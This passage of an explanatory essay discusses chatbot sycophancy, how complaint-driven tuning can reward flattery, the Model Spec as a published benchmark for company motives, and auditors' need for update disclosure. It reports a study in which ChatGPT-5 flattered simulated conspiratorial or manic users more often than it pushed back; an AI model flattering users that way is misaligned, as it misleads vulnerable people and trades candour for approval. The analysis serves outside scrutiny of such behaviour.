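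OpenAI promised only that sycophancy would not rise with the warming, not that it would be low, and outsiders have had little chance to check. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in the chat window in early October 2025, after the warming, with a simulated user who had conspiratorial or manic ideas. The model averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, counting stronger instances more heavily, and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. Plenty of sycophancy therefore remained, at least with this kind of user. But the researchers hadn't tested the chat window before the change, so their results don't show whether the warming caused any of it.

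Complaints about tone are hard to act on because users may call a reply cold when its content upset them. Suppose a chatbot criticises 1,000 business plans, all correctly, and 120 users complain that it is cold. Twenty of them disliked the wording, and the other 100 disliked hearing that their plan was weak. Kinder wording might satisfy the 20, but to get below 100 complaints the company may have to make the criticism vaguer or leave it out. A company that judged its updates by the number of complaints would then reward flattery, much as OpenAI did in April 2025.

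Ignoring complaints would also be a mistake, since users' reports have helped companies find real problems. A company can take a complaint about wording seriously and still check that the model hasn't become less candid. For instance, it could give the old and new versions the same flawed business plans and count the flaws each version mentions.

### What a published rule can show

A company can also publish rules for how its models should behave, which users can compare with its explanations. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that now guide the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

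A rule published before a change is better evidence of a company's intentions than an explanation it gives after complaints. If a company's rules already required candour when its chatbot began to disagree more, its claim that it wanted the change would be more credible. If a chatbot flatters people despite a rule against flattery, the flattery could be a side effect or a fault, or the company could have written the rule for show.

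Outsiders can test a claimed motive by looking for its other effects. Suppose a chatbot has become colder, and its company says it was trying to make feedback more honest. A user thinks this explanation and cost-cutting are equally likely. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the new version corrects more mistakes than the old one if the company wanted honesty, but only a 30% chance if it wanted to save money. If tests show that it does correct more mistakes, the probability of the company's explanation rises from 50% to 73% (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15)). If they show that it doesn't, the probability falls to 22% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35)).

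These invented numbers apply only if the company has one motive or the other, but a company can want honesty and savings at once. Even if the behaviour matched the rule perfectly, the company could still have a second motive it preferred not to mention.

It is also hard to check replies against broad values. A warm reply and a curt one can both be honest and caring, so neither would clearly break the Model Spec. A rule such as "don't open with praise" would be much easier to check. The October revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better replies, but it leaves outsiders with fewer specific promises about tone.

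Outside auditors also need to know which version they are testing. Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour between August and October 2025, and argue from it that audits can't be reliable unless companies disclose their updates. They add that there is no practical way to test OpenAI's router automatically on a large scale. If a company changes its model between two tests without telling anyone, an auditor may attribute the difference to the wrong update.
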